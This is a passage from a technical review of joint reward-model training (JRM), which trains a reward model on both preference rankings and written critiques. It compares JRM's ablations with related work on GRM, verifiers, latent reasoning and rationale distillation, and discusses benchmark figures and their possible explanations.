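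On held-out Open Assistant pairs, the untrained model agreed with human judges 32.0% of the time when it answered directly. The full written procedure reached 49.1%, and the model trained on its verdicts reached 58.4%. On MT-bench, a set of questions from other sources, the three figures were 28.1%, 64.5% and 72.4%. The written procedure used more than 2,000 tokens per judgement, compared with four for the trained model.

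A model that had only learned the written procedure shouldn't beat it by nine points, so something else must have contributed. The most likely cause is the filter, which limited the training data to verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. Swapping the answers changed the untrained model's verdict on 56.7% of the Open Assistant pairs, the written procedure's on 30.4%, and the trained model's on 12.2%. A model whose verdict depends on the order can match a given human verdict in at most one of the two orders, so reducing that dependence raises agreement even without a better understanding of the answers.

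Some controls help separate the effect of the written evaluation from that of extra training. In one of the other tasks, the model joins the last letters of several words, and the written method first rephrases the question. Training on the model's own direct answers, filtered for consistency, raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. Training on answers produced after rephrasing raised it to 98%. So more than half of the improvement needed no intermediate text. In judging, the written evaluations seem to have mattered more. If the eight MT-bench categories count equally, training on the model's own direct verdicts gives about 61% agreement, compared with about 72% for the Branch-Solve-Merge verdicts.

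The gains on MT-bench are evidence against a shortcut that works only on Open Assistant questions. They don't establish that the judge works through steps it doesn't write, because no experiment varied the number of steps a judgement requires. Better features and the weaker order bias would be enough to explain the results. The trained judge remained behind GPT-4 on reasoning, coding and information extraction, where judging an answer may involve working one out. But it was ahead on mathematics, so the gap doesn't simply depend on how many steps a judgement takes.

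In one of the remaining tasks, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. Training on final answers brought accuracy to 75.7%, close to the 77.2% of the written method. Only the number of flips matters, not their order, so a network can count them all at once. The trained model also wrote about 50 tokens per answer, which gave it some room to work while answering. Its four-token verdicts on chat answers show more clearly what fits into very few passes.

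The judging result is encouraging for JRM, since training can evidently make a network's immediate verdicts much better. It is less informative about the value of critiques as training text, because Yu and colleagues discarded the evaluations and kept only the verdicts.

Researchers can also measure what written reasoning contributes without training a separate model. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a system that reads a model's probabilities for a fixed set of options at the answer position, lets the model write a thought, and then reads the probabilities for the same options again. Any change in the choice comes from the thought, since the weights and the options stay the same. The system uses Qwen3.5, which has some recurrent layers that carry a running state from one token to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is about ordinary attention layers and doesn't automatically apply to such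 a design. JRM's backbone is an ordinary transformer, so the theorem's limit still applies to it.

### Hidden steps that still take extra passes

Researchers use the terms "implicit reasoning" and "latent reasoning" for several different methods. *SIM-CoT* (2025) distinguishes methods that internalise knowledge, change the architecture, construct latent reasoning without training, or generate latent steps one after another. The last kind is easy to confuse with JRM because neither produces readable reasoning.

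Coconut, a well-known example, feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word and feeding in the word, as an ordinary model does. Each state fed back this way, called a continuous thought, takes one more pass through the layers. With six continuous thoughts before an answer, the longest chain of sequential computation is about seven times as long as in a single pass, so the network gets much of the benefit of writing out steps without being confined to words.

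The extra passes can improve accuracy. In the comparison by You and colleagues, the billion-weight Llama model solves 55.2% of GSM8K with six continuous thoughts under a method called CODI. It solves 54.1% with written steps, which average about 25 tokens, and 19.8% with gradual removal, which uses no intermediate steps of any kind. The baselines with and without written steps follow the training protocols of earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 35 points is hard to attribute to protocol.

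Extra passes aren't enough by themselves, though. Coconut also takes six continuous thoughts but reaches only 21.2% with the same Llama model. *SIM-CoT*'s account of the training signals suggests a reason. Coconut learns only from the final answer, while CODI also learns from a written reasoning process. A network apparently needs detailed training to use additional steps, much as GPT-2 Large's 36 layers were useless for multiplication until the network was trained to use them.

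*Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of continuous thought, which blends the input vectors of many tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, replacing these blends with ordinary tokens lowers accuracy from 84.5% to 83.2% on GSM8K, and from 58.4% to 54.6% on a harder collection called MATH. Both versions go through intermediate steps before they answer, so the experiment doesn't test how the model would do without them.

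High scores for latent reasoning are thus poor evidence that JRM reasons in its single pass. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) write in *LoRi* that methods for internalising chains of thought often do worse than writing them out. They present a training method that comes close to the accuracy of written reasoning on mathematics.

A reward model could in principle generate a few continuous thoughts before giving its score. Six extra passes would take little compute compared with a 200-token critique, and the number of passes could vary by case. You et al. train a small additional head that determines when to stop, and harder problems tend to get more steps, although the correlation is only 0.26 on test problems. JRM cannot vary its steps this way, so it applies the same number of layers to an instruction to brighten the sky as to a list of twenty swaps.

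## Experiments that add or remove the generation task

The most direct test of joint training is to train a reward model twice, with and without the generation loss, and compare how well the two versions judge new outputs. Researchers have published such comparisons for mathematics solutions, chat responses and edited photographs since 2021. If the version with the generation loss does better, the comparison shows that the loss helped, but not how. The kind of text each model learns to generate offers some evidence about how, because only JRM's text contains evaluations.

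### Learning to solve and to check

*Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) trained one network both to solve mathematics problems and to recognise correct solutions. The network generates each solution as a bare formula. For a problem that asks how many workers could finish a project in 20 days if 12 workers take 25, the target text is 25 * 12 / 20. A small classifier takes the hidden state at the end of a formula and estimates whether it is correct. The generation and classification losses have equal weight. To solve a new problem, the network generates ten formulas and the classifier picks one.

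On Math23K, a Chinese collection of about 23,000 problems, the jointly trained system solved 85.4%, compared with 83.2% when the researchers trained a generator and a ranker separately. This 2.2-point difference measures the whole system, including the formulas the ranker has to choose from, so it doesn't by itself show that learning to generate improves ranking. Without the ranker, the jointly trained network solved 83.4% of the problems, and a network trained only to generate solved 80.8%. Ranking therefore added 2.0 points under joint training and 2.4 under separate training, correcting about 12% of the generator's errors in both cases. So learning to rank improved the generator, but the ranker doesn't seem to have benefited from learning to generate, which is the effect JRM relies on.

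Even the generator's improvement may depend on how the researchers chose the training examples. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the ranker's set of candidate formulas after every epoch to include the network's latest mistakes. When they kept the original candidates throughout, accuracy was 83.1%, no better than with separate training.

The full system outscored the network trained only to generate by 0.6 points on problems with one operation and by 17.6 points on problems with five, which make up only 3.4% of the test set. The ranker offers a simpler explanation for this pattern than hidden computation, which would also fit it. The full system gets ten attempts at each problem, and a long formula has more places for an error that the ranker can catch.

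Cobbe and colleagues ran a cleaner test of judging ability in the same year. In their system, a separate network writes the solutions, so any difference between two verifiers must come from how well they judge. The verifier estimates after every token whether the solution is correct. Its reward head has only two trained parameters, which shift and scale the language head's output for one reserved token to produce the score.

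Cobbe and colleagues used worked solutions written by people for the generation task, and simply added the two losses. Half the training data were labelled attempts by the solution-writing network, and half were human solutions. Since there were 100 attempts for each problem, the verifier was trained on each human solution about 100 times. The researchers call the joint version "a strict improvement" over a verifier trained only to judge, though they show the comparison as a graph and don't quantify the gain.

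They reason that a verifier that models the language of solutions better should more easily distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Starting the verifier from the trained solution-writing network instead of the original language model also helped slightly, which fits this explanation. Neither result requires the verifier to work through the steps of a solution. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that their verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics, because small verifiers remained effective at judging the solutions of much larger models.

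### GRM's generation loss

GRM extended joint training to chat responses. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* to help reward models cope with prompts and responses unlike their training data. Despite the shared surname, this is a different group from the one behind JRM. The generation task uses the preferred response from each preference pair, so the method needs no additional data.

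The total loss has the same form as JRM's, but with this term in place of the ordinary generation loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log p(y_c \mid x)\big).$$

Here $y_c$ is the preferred response, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the function that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. For responses of realistic length, $L_{\text{reg}}$ is nearly equal to the ordinary generation loss multiplied by $\beta$, despite its different form. If a response has 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.5 per token, $\log p$ is −300 and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is 30, a tenth of the summed generation loss.

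Although the default $\alpha$ is only 0.01, the text loss of 30 in this example contributes 0.3, close to the 0.37 from a typical ranking loss. Measured by gradients, with the text loss converted to an average per token, the text has about a fifth of the ranking's weight. JRM's $\alpha$ of 0.7 gives the text 2.3 times the ranking's weight, assuming that JRM averages its generation loss. The text's relative weight is therefore roughly 10 times higher in JRM, although comparing $\alpha$ alone would give a factor of more than 200.

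An experiment supports this conversion. Yang, Ding and colleagues also trained a reward model using the ordinary generation loss with an $\alpha$ of 0.001, which by the same arithmetic should be equivalent to their default. The model's accuracy was within two points of the default's on every test in that experiment.

### How a new head can damage old features

Their main explanation for why text should help is feature distortion, the damage to hidden states that Pan and colleagues also warn about. Kumar and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 with experiments on image recognition. A language model's hidden states already organise a great deal of information before preference training, but the reward head starts with random weights. If the head is linear with weights $u$, the score for a hidden state $h$ is $u \cdot h$, and the ranking loss pushes the hidden state of the preferred response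 in the direction of $u$. That direction is arbitrary at the start of training, so the backbone initially changes to fit random weights.

These changes to the hidden states do little harm on familiar inputs, because the head and the hidden states adapt to each other during training. But the updates may change the hidden states of unfamiliar inputs differently, or hardly at all, so the head may not fit them. A generation loss limits the damage because the language head is already trained and works only if the hidden states keep roughly their original organisation. Updates that scramble them make the text harder to predict, which raises the loss.

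If this account is right, a reward model with a frozen backbone should sometimes do better on unfamiliar data than one with a trainable backbone, even though far fewer of its parameters are trained. Yang, Ding and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, with 8,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. On held-out pairs from the same collection, the trainable version scored 66.1% and the frozen version 62.2%. On HHH-Alignment, which tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the trainable version scored 65.1% and the frozen version 68.8%. On human preferences between answers to MT-Bench questions, the two were nearly equal, at 67.7% and 67.6%. GRM beat both versions on all three tests.

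So the predicted damage appeared on one of the two unfamiliar tests. With 40,000 pairs, the trainable version beat the frozen one on every test, so the damage no longer showed up. Distortion may still hold back a model trained on more data even if the benefits of training outweigh it, but comparing the model with a frozen backbone can't reveal that.

### The adversarial argument

Yang, Ding and colleagues also derive a generation loss from a different starting point. A reward model should hold up against a policy that seeks out responses it overrates, so they propose to train it against the worst case:

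$$\min_\theta \Big[ L_{\text{rank}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi J(\theta, \pi) \Big], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\,[r_\theta(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\pi$ for the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the language model the policy starts from. KL measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $J$ is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, and $\gamma$ determines how much the worst case counts.

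The policy that maximises $J$ has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. Solving this formula for $r_\theta$ and fixing the zero point of the scale so that preferred responses score zero on average turns the worst-case term into

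$$-\gamma \beta\, \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi^*(y_c \mid x)] + \text{constant},$$

which is a generation loss on the preferred responses. The intuition is that if a reward model overrates some kind of junk, the best policy against it moves probability to the junk, and the preferred responses become less likely. Penalising the reward model for that drop discourages it from overrating anything.

This derivation gives a reason to try a generation loss, but it does not explain why GRM works. The scores completely determine $\pi^*$, so the preferred responses can become more likely under $\pi^*$ only if the scores change. GRM replaces $\pi^*$ with a language head that has its own weights, so the two tasks are connected only through the backbone. The head can learn to make those responses more likely without any score changing.

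Yang, Ding and colleagues also tested a variant that replaces the language head with a penalty for giving preferred responses low scores. With 400,000 training pairs, the variant raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 75.0%, while GRM reached 79.8%. With 40,000 pairs, it made almost no difference. The variant isn't a fair test of the adversarial argument because it leaves out $Z(x)$, which compares the preferred responses with everything else the policy might write. But the results do suggest that much of GRM's gain depends on predicting text.

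### What GRM gains, and from which text

The table shows the percentage of pairs that Gemma 2B ranked correctly after different kinds of training. "General text" means that the generation loss used web pages, scientific papers and books instead of preferred responses.

| Training pairs | Text for the generation loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | None | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
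| 400,000 | Preferred responses | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | General text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| 40,000 | None | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Preferred responses | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | General text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |

The gains are larger on the two unfamiliar tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, than on Unified-Feedback, as the feature-distortion account predicts. On both unfamiliar tests, GRM trained on 40,000 preference pairs beats the ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. Training three ordinary reward models and averaging their scores is a standard way to make scores more robust. With 400,000 pairs, this method scores 73.7% on MT-Bench, slightly better than GRM, and 76.8% on HHH-Alignment, worse than GRM.

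The rows for general text are the most informative about JRM, because random web pages are unrelated to the responses in the preference data and don't evaluate them. Yet with 400,000 pairs, training on these pages provides nearly the whole gain. With 40,000 pairs, training on the preferred responses works clearly better on HHH-Alignment, perhaps because it also familiarises the network with the kind of text it must score. The general-text results are strong evidence that a reward model can improve considerably without learning any reasoning about quality, and part of JRM's gain could have the same source.

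Results are less consistent on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark for reward models with four groups of comparisons: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. With the larger Mistral 7B as the starting model, GRM with a linear head raised the average from 76.3% to 79.5% after training on 400,000 pairs, and from 68.2% to 78.3% after training on 40,000. About 60% of the gain with 40,000 pairs came from the reasoning group, which rose from 57.9% to 82.5%.

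Label smoothing, which involves no text generation, raised the reasoning score to 79.7% in the same setting, nearly as high as training with text generation did. It treats every preference label as slightly uncertain, which discourages the model from extreme confidence. The low starting score therefore seems to reflect a fault in the ordinary training run, such as overfitting, more than a lack of reasoning ability.

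The reasoning scores for Gemma 2B are even more erratic. With 400,000 pairs, the ordinary model scored 65.3%, GRM 65.2% with its default two-layer head and 69.3% with a linear head, and label smoothing 77.4%. With 40,000 pairs, the linear-head version of GRM scored 77.0%, higher than with ten times as much data. The default version fell to 61.5%, below the ordinary model's 64.8%. Another version of the generation loss, which rewards the language head for making the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, lowered the score to 51.2%, about chance. These scores vary too much after small changes in the method to support a claim about reasoning in either direction.

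The RewardBench averages improve more consistently. Yang, Ding and colleagues report 16 combinations of starting model, data size, reward head and generation loss, and 15 of them beat the corresponding ordinary model. They also trained all the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, whereas the main experiments adjusted only small added matrices. The fully trained model reached 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model trained from the same starting model on the same preference data.

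### Why the hidden states matter so much

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to care about what happens to the hidden states. It compares reward models that have a reward head with implicit reward models, which don't. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more likely it is under the trained language model than under the original one. Both types can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, but the implicit ones often generalise worse.

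The difference comes from how a correction spreads. Suppose that the preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark." and that, for simplicity, only the weights of a linear reward head change. One training step on the pair then changes the score of any other response by

$$\eta\,(1 - P)\; h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_c - h_r),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $P$ is the predicted probability of the correct preference, and $h_{\text{new}}$, $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the new, chosen and rejected responses. "A shark and a dolphin" contains the same information in a different order. If the backbone gives it a hidden state close to $h_c$, its score rises as well. An implicit reward model instead raises the probability of particular tokens in a particular order, which may do nothing for the rephrased answer or even lower its score.

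Razin and colleagues trained both reward heads and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The reward heads were more robust to paraphrased or translated test responses. But when the test moved to mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

These experiments test joint training only indirectly, because they don't add a generation loss to a model with a reward head, but they make GRM's results easier to understand. If the head generalises through the hidden states, training that keeps those states sensibly organised should help the head judge responses it has never seen. The results on mathematics and code are a reason not to expect too much from this, because hidden states that work well for rephrased chat answers evidently don't guarantee good judgements in a new subject.

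### JRM with and without critiques

Yang and colleagues measure how JRM's critiques affect its accuracy on two benchmarks for judging edited images. The model scores each edit separately, and its accuracy is the proportion of comparisons in which it ranks the edits correctly. EditReward-Bench has an overall result and a result for judging whether edits follow the prompt. Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2; Hu et al., 2025) has separate results for single-image and multi-image tasks.

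MMRB2 is probably a better test of generalisation than EditReward-Bench. JRM trains on preference pairs from EditReward, and the introduction to the first version of the JRM paper attributes EditReward-Bench to the same team, although the results section cites a different one. If the introduction is right, the comparisons in EditReward-Bench may resemble the training data fairly closely.

JRM scores 85.1% on EditReward-Bench and 69.3% on MMRB2. The scalar model EditReward scores 79.2% and 65.7%, and GPT-5, which wrote JRM's critiques, scores 75.5% and 61.9%. JRM also learned from human preferences, which may help explain why it outperforms GPT-5.

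JRM leads EditReward by 5.6 points on MMRB2 tasks with several images and by 3.1 on tasks with one, which fits the claim that critiques help a network relate different parts of the input. On EditReward-Bench, its lead is 5.9 points overall but 2.2 for following the prompt. One would expect a larger lead on prompt following than overall if the critiques helped mainly by teaching JRM to check instructions. The two models also have different backbones, and a newer backbone might handle several images better without any critiques.

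Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the text by training the same Qwen3-VL backbone with different weights $\alpha$ on the language loss. At $\alpha = 0$, the network learns only from preferences.

| Language weight α | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.3 | 83.2 | 68.3 |
| 0.5 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| 0.7 | 85.1 | 69.3 |
| 0.9 | 84.7 | 70.9 |

Every setting with text beats the one without it on both benchmarks. The lowest weight, an $\alpha$ of 0.3, provides most of the improvement, with 4.0 of the 5.9 points that JRM gains on EditReward-Bench and 3.1 of the 4.1 on MMRB2.

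The smaller differences are harder to interpret. According to a note in the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues picked the best saved checkpoint separately for each benchmark at every setting except 0.7. This tends to inflate the results for the other settings, including the one without text, so it can't explain why 0.7 beats 0. But the two results for 0.9 may come from different checkpoints.

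Results also vary by chance between training runs. Yang and colleagues average each benchmark result over five seeds at test time, which doesn't measure how much two separately trained reward models would differ. A gap of four to six points that appears on two benchmarks and at several settings is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the gaps of around half a point between neighbouring settings could easily be.

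The gain also combines the effect of generating text with the effect of the extra information in GPT-5's judgements. The judgements' contribution can't be inferred from the size of the gain, because GRM gained between 1 and 8 points from text that contained no judgements.

### Checking for the effect of the backbone

EditReward's published results come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model than JRM's usual backbone. Yang and colleagues retrained JRM on the older model to make the comparison fairer.

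| Reward model | Backbone | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.2 | 65.7 |
| JRM | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7 | 68.4 |
| JRM | Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.1 | 69.3 |

On the same backbone, JRM leads EditReward by 4.5 points on EditReward-Bench and 2.7 on MMRB2, so the newer backbone explains only a minor part of its original lead. But EditReward's scores come from earlier published results, so the two models may differ in training details as well as in the use of critiques. Yang and colleagues don't report a run at $\alpha = 0$ on the older backbone that would remove this doubt.

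On the newer backbone, Yang and colleagues' training without critiques produces a model that matches EditReward on EditReward-Bench and scores half a point lower on MMRB2. Their training procedure therefore doesn't seem to have a large advantage apart from the critiques, and it is unlikely to have one on the older backbone only.

### How much text is too much

Training a network on two tasks might make it worse at both, since improving at one can require changes that hurt the other. GRM shows signs of this when the generation loss gets more weight. Yang, Ding and colleagues report that setting $\alpha$ to 0.1, ten times their default, gave weaker results on unfamiliar data than smaller values did. With the ordinary generation loss and 40,000 pairs, raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%, only about two points above the model trained without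 text generation.

JRM performs well with much more weight on text generation than GRM does. For 200-token responses, GRM's $\alpha$ of 0.1 would make the generation loss count about 2.2 times as much as the ranking loss. JRM has nearly the same balance at a generation weight of 0.7, if it averages its generation loss. At this balance, GRM's performance has fallen from its peak, whereas JRM gets its best result on EditReward-Bench. Even at 0.9, where the ranking loss has a tenth of the total weight, JRM scores far above the model trained without text generation.

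One explanation is that critiques are more useful for judging than preferred responses are, so the network keeps benefiting as their weight grows. Yang and colleagues favour a similar explanation and argue that the text does more than regularise the network (keep it from fitting the preference data too closely). But the two experiments differ in many other ways. JRM has a much larger backbone than the Gemma model used in most of GRM's additional tests, it works with images, and its treatment of the generation loss is uncertain. The contrast is suggestive, but a proper test would need to use GRM-style text in JRM's setup.

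Another result from Razin and colleagues weakens the worry that writing and judging compete. They trained a 1-billion-weight language model as an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The model told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of the test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a model with a reward head, but it couldn't produce a single valid route. A model can therefore judge through its own text probabilities without mastering generation. Similarly, JRM wouldn't need to write excellent critiques for its scores to benefit from training on them.

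The training curves for JRM are a further hint that the two tasks help each other. Yang and colleagues report that the ranking loss falls faster and more steadily with critiques than without them, whereas pure regularisation would normally make the training pairs harder to fit. If the curves show the ranking loss before it is multiplied by $1 - \alpha$, the critiques must be helping the network to find features that also predict preferences. This could happen without hidden computation, since clearer information about the colour of the grass would also speed up the ranking task.

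## Experiments that change what the training text says

A critique describes the pictures, compares them with the instruction and gives a verdict. Training with and without the generation task can't show which of these parts helps the reward model. Yang and colleagues therefore retrained JRM on several altered versions of the text, keeping the same 200,000 samples, images, preference labels and architecture. If JRM's gain comes from evaluative reasoning, training on text without any evaluation should produce little of that gain.

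### Four texts for the same samples

GPT-5 wrote the captions from the instruction and both images. Each caption briefly describes the original, the edited version and the main visible change. The prompt forbids judging the edit's quality or whether it follows the instruction. For edit B, which turned the cat into a dog but left the grass green, GPT-5 might write only that a dog has replaced the cat on the lawn.

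As with the standard critiques, GPT-5 wrote the unscored critiques from the instruction and both images, evaluating the edit region by region, but it wasn't shown the score or allowed to give one. A good unscored critique of edit B would mention that the grass is still green.

The shuffled critiques are the standard ones, reassigned to samples at random. A photograph of a cat might come with a critique of a repainted car. The text is still fluent and the preference labels are still correct, but almost every critique describes the wrong picture.

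The table shows the accuracy of each version in per cent, with the change from training on preferences alone.

| Text for the generation loss | EditReward-Bench | Change | MMRB2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | – | 65.2 | – |
| Captions | 82.3 | +3.1 | 67.1 | +1.9 |
| Unscored critiques | 84.0 | +4.8 | 68.2 | +3.0 |
| Scored critiques | 85.1 | +5.9 | 69.3 | +4.1 |
| Shuffled critiques | 68.3 | −10.9 | 59.2 | −6.0 |

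Captions provide 53% of the full gain on EditReward-Bench and 46% on MMRB2, even though they contain no evaluation. Unscored critiques provide 81% and 73%. Replacing captions with unscored critiques adds 1.7 points on EditReward-Bench and 1.1 on MMRB2, and giving GPT-5 the score adds another 1.1 on both.

Even the step from captions to unscored critiques may not measure the value of evaluation. The captions are short, have no box coordinates, and mostly describe what changed, while the fault in an edit is often something that stayed the same, like the green grass. Critiques include such details because they assess the edit against the whole instruction, so the network may benefit from the extra facts and learn nothing from the judgement.

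The last step has a similar problem. The scored critiques treat instruction following and visual quality separately, while the unscored critiques cover both in a single prompt. The extra 1.1 points could come from this separation, from the scores, or from both.

The one-point steps could also be chance, since Yang and colleagues don't report training any of these reward models more than once, though they did repeat the reinforcement learning with JRM three times. The limited size of the test set adds more uncertainty. An accuracy of 69% on 1,000 comparisons, for example, has a standard error of about 1.5 points, though the difference between two models tested on the same comparisons is usually less noisy. The five versions rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but that doesn't rule out chance, because a lucky training run would raise both results. The damage from shuffling is much too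 large to be chance, and the gain from captions on EditReward-Bench is probably real.

### Critiques that fit a known verdict

The most effective training text is a critique that GPT-5 wrote to justify a score it had already been given. How much the score changes the critique probably depends on whether GPT-5 would have reached a similar verdict without it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares explanations that the same model wrote with and without the correct label, in a task about how persuasive images are. When the model found the label by itself, the two explanations were about 92% similar in meaning. Automatic similarity measures tend to give high values to any two texts on the same subject, so this is only weak evidence that the label made little difference.

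It also leaves out the cases where the model's judgement differs from the label. These are common in image editing, where GPT-5 gets many of the benchmark comparisons wrong. If GPT-5 is about as accurate on the training samples, many unscored critiques must favour the wrong edit. JRM still gets most of its gain from the unscored critiques, which suggests that accurate observations about the pictures matter more than the right conclusion.

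### Why shuffled critiques do harm

Training on shuffled critiques gives worse results than training on no text. So the content of the text affects the features that the reward head uses. If the two tasks relied on separate parts of the backbone, shuffled critiques would do little harm.

The 11-point drop is unlikely to come from the text leaving the ranking loss with too little influence alone, because JRM trained on correct critiques still does well when the ranking loss has very little weight.

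The shuffled text more likely harms the backbone's training. Each critique describes some other photograph, so the network predicts it best by ignoring the photograph it is given. The training settings allow for ten epochs, and once the samples repeat, the network can also lower the loss by memorising which critique goes with which photograph. Neither would help it represent what a picture shows. This explanation is plausible, but no measurement of the shuffled model confirms it.

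The experiment doesn't quite support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that JRM's gains don't come from arbitrary text or random regularisation. Shuffled critiques are misleading, and the harm they do could hide a benefit from regularisation. The general text that helped GRM wasn't paired with a prompt it could contradict. The equivalent test for JRM would use ordinary text without pictures.

Shuffling the critiques can't separate reasoning from facts either. A misplaced critique contains the wrong objects and comparisons, and often the wrong verdict, so accuracy would fall whether correct critiques teach the network to work through an evaluation or only to register facts such as the colour of the grass.

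### Rationales for classifiers and question-answerers

Researchers have tried more varied texts on ordinary classification and question answering, where the explanation of an answer is usually called a rationale. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small T5 language models both to give an answer and to write a rationale for it. The rationales came from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, which produced them together with its own answers. The total loss resembles JRM's:

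$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}.$$

A prefix on the input determines whether T5 outputs the answer or the rationale. T5 generates each as a separate sequence, so it can answer without writing a rationale.

The T5 model with 220 million weights improved on all four tests when trained on the full training data. The largest gain was on ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one text follows from another, where accuracy rose from 43.6% to 49.6%. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.5% on arithmetic word problems and by about a point on the other two tests. The gains mostly disappeared when the model had to write the rationale and then the answer in one sequence, with changes between −0.8 and +0.5 points.

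These results support the basic idea behind JRM, since training a model to predict explanations improved its answers even when it gave no explanation. They are weak evidence about the cause, because Hsieh and colleagues didn't try scrambled, swapped or purely descriptive text. When they replaced PaLM with a 20-billion-parameter model, the rationales helped less on every test, though by only 0.04 points on commonsense questions.

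In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested which parts of the rationales matter. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each question with its correct answer and asked for a rationale, so these rationales also justify a known label. They trained GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with the rationale either before or after the answer. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the nine combinations of model and question set.

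| Training text | Text before the answer | Text after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Full rationale | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Rationale with its tokens reordered | 32.7 | 72.0 |
| 15 most influential tokens | – | 74.2 |
| The same 15 tokens, reordered | – | 73.8 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | – | 64.8 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for JRM because these language models process text from left to right, so an answer that comes first can't depend on the rationale, just as JRM's score can't depend on a critique. Rationales after the answer worked better than rationales before it, and reordering their tokens still kept 7.1 of the 8.3 points gained.

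One training question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. Its rationale is that bodybuilders typically have more strength, which could help them throw faster. The researchers estimated how strongly each token in a rationale affected the answer of a model that writes its rationale first. The most influential tokens in this example include "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". Rationales averaged 36 tokens, and using only the 15 most influential worked slightly better than using the whole text. Words that merely resemble the answer gave no gain, so the useful words seem to be those that connect the answer with the question.

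Placing reordered text before the answer severely hurt performance. On QuaRel, where every question has two options, all three models scored below the 50% that guessing would give. They probably often failed to produce a valid answer, since Wadhwa and colleagues saw models fill their entire output limit with mask symbols after training on heavily masked rationales. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports cases where training with even sensible rationales before the answer lowered performance. Replacing those rationales with blank sequences of the same length restored performance to the level of label-only training, so the damage came from the content rather than the format or the extra computation.

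### Reordered words and exchanged texts

Scrambled rationales help while shuffled critiques hurt, which is what one would expect if the words have to fit the sample. Scrambling reorders the tokens, which ruins the grammar but leaves the right words with the right question, so "strength" still appears with the bodybuilder. JRM's shuffling keeps every sentence intact but moves it to the wrong photograph.

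The success of scrambled text doesn't make reasoning irrelevant, because scrambling preserves intermediate ideas such as strength, which links a bodybuilder to a fast pitch. Scrambling mainly removes relations that depend on grammar. A scrambled critique of edit B would still contain "grass", "green" and "blue", but the network could no longer learn from it which colour the user wanted and which the picture shows.

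There is also a small doubt about how thoroughly Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the text. In their printed example, the words appear in almost exactly reverse order. If their program did this to every rationale, the text kept a regular order that a network could learn.

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, trained image classifiers to learn new visual categories from very few examples. During training only, the classifiers also predicted captions. This raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.3% on ShapeWorld, a set of artificial pictures in which each category is a spatial relation between two shapes, and from 58.0% to 61.2% on photographs of birds.

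Reordering the words in the captions reduced their benefit for birds but made little difference for ShapeWorld, even though "above" and "below" mean little without word order. Mu and colleagues suggest that the classifier could often infer the relation from the pictures once the words had identified the shapes. When they exchanged captions between tasks, the bird classifier did no worse than one trained without captions, but the ShapeWorld classifier did worse. The text loss had four times as much weight in ShapeWorld, which may partly explain why.

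Exchanging text therefore doesn't always hurt, whether in training or in the explanations in prompts. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) swaps the explanations that accompany worked examples and finds mixed effects within a dataset, but consistent harm when the explanations come from a different dataset. JRM's drop of 11 points is large for this kind of experiment, and may be partly due to its long, specific critiques, which give the network a lot of wrong detail to fit when they are swapped.

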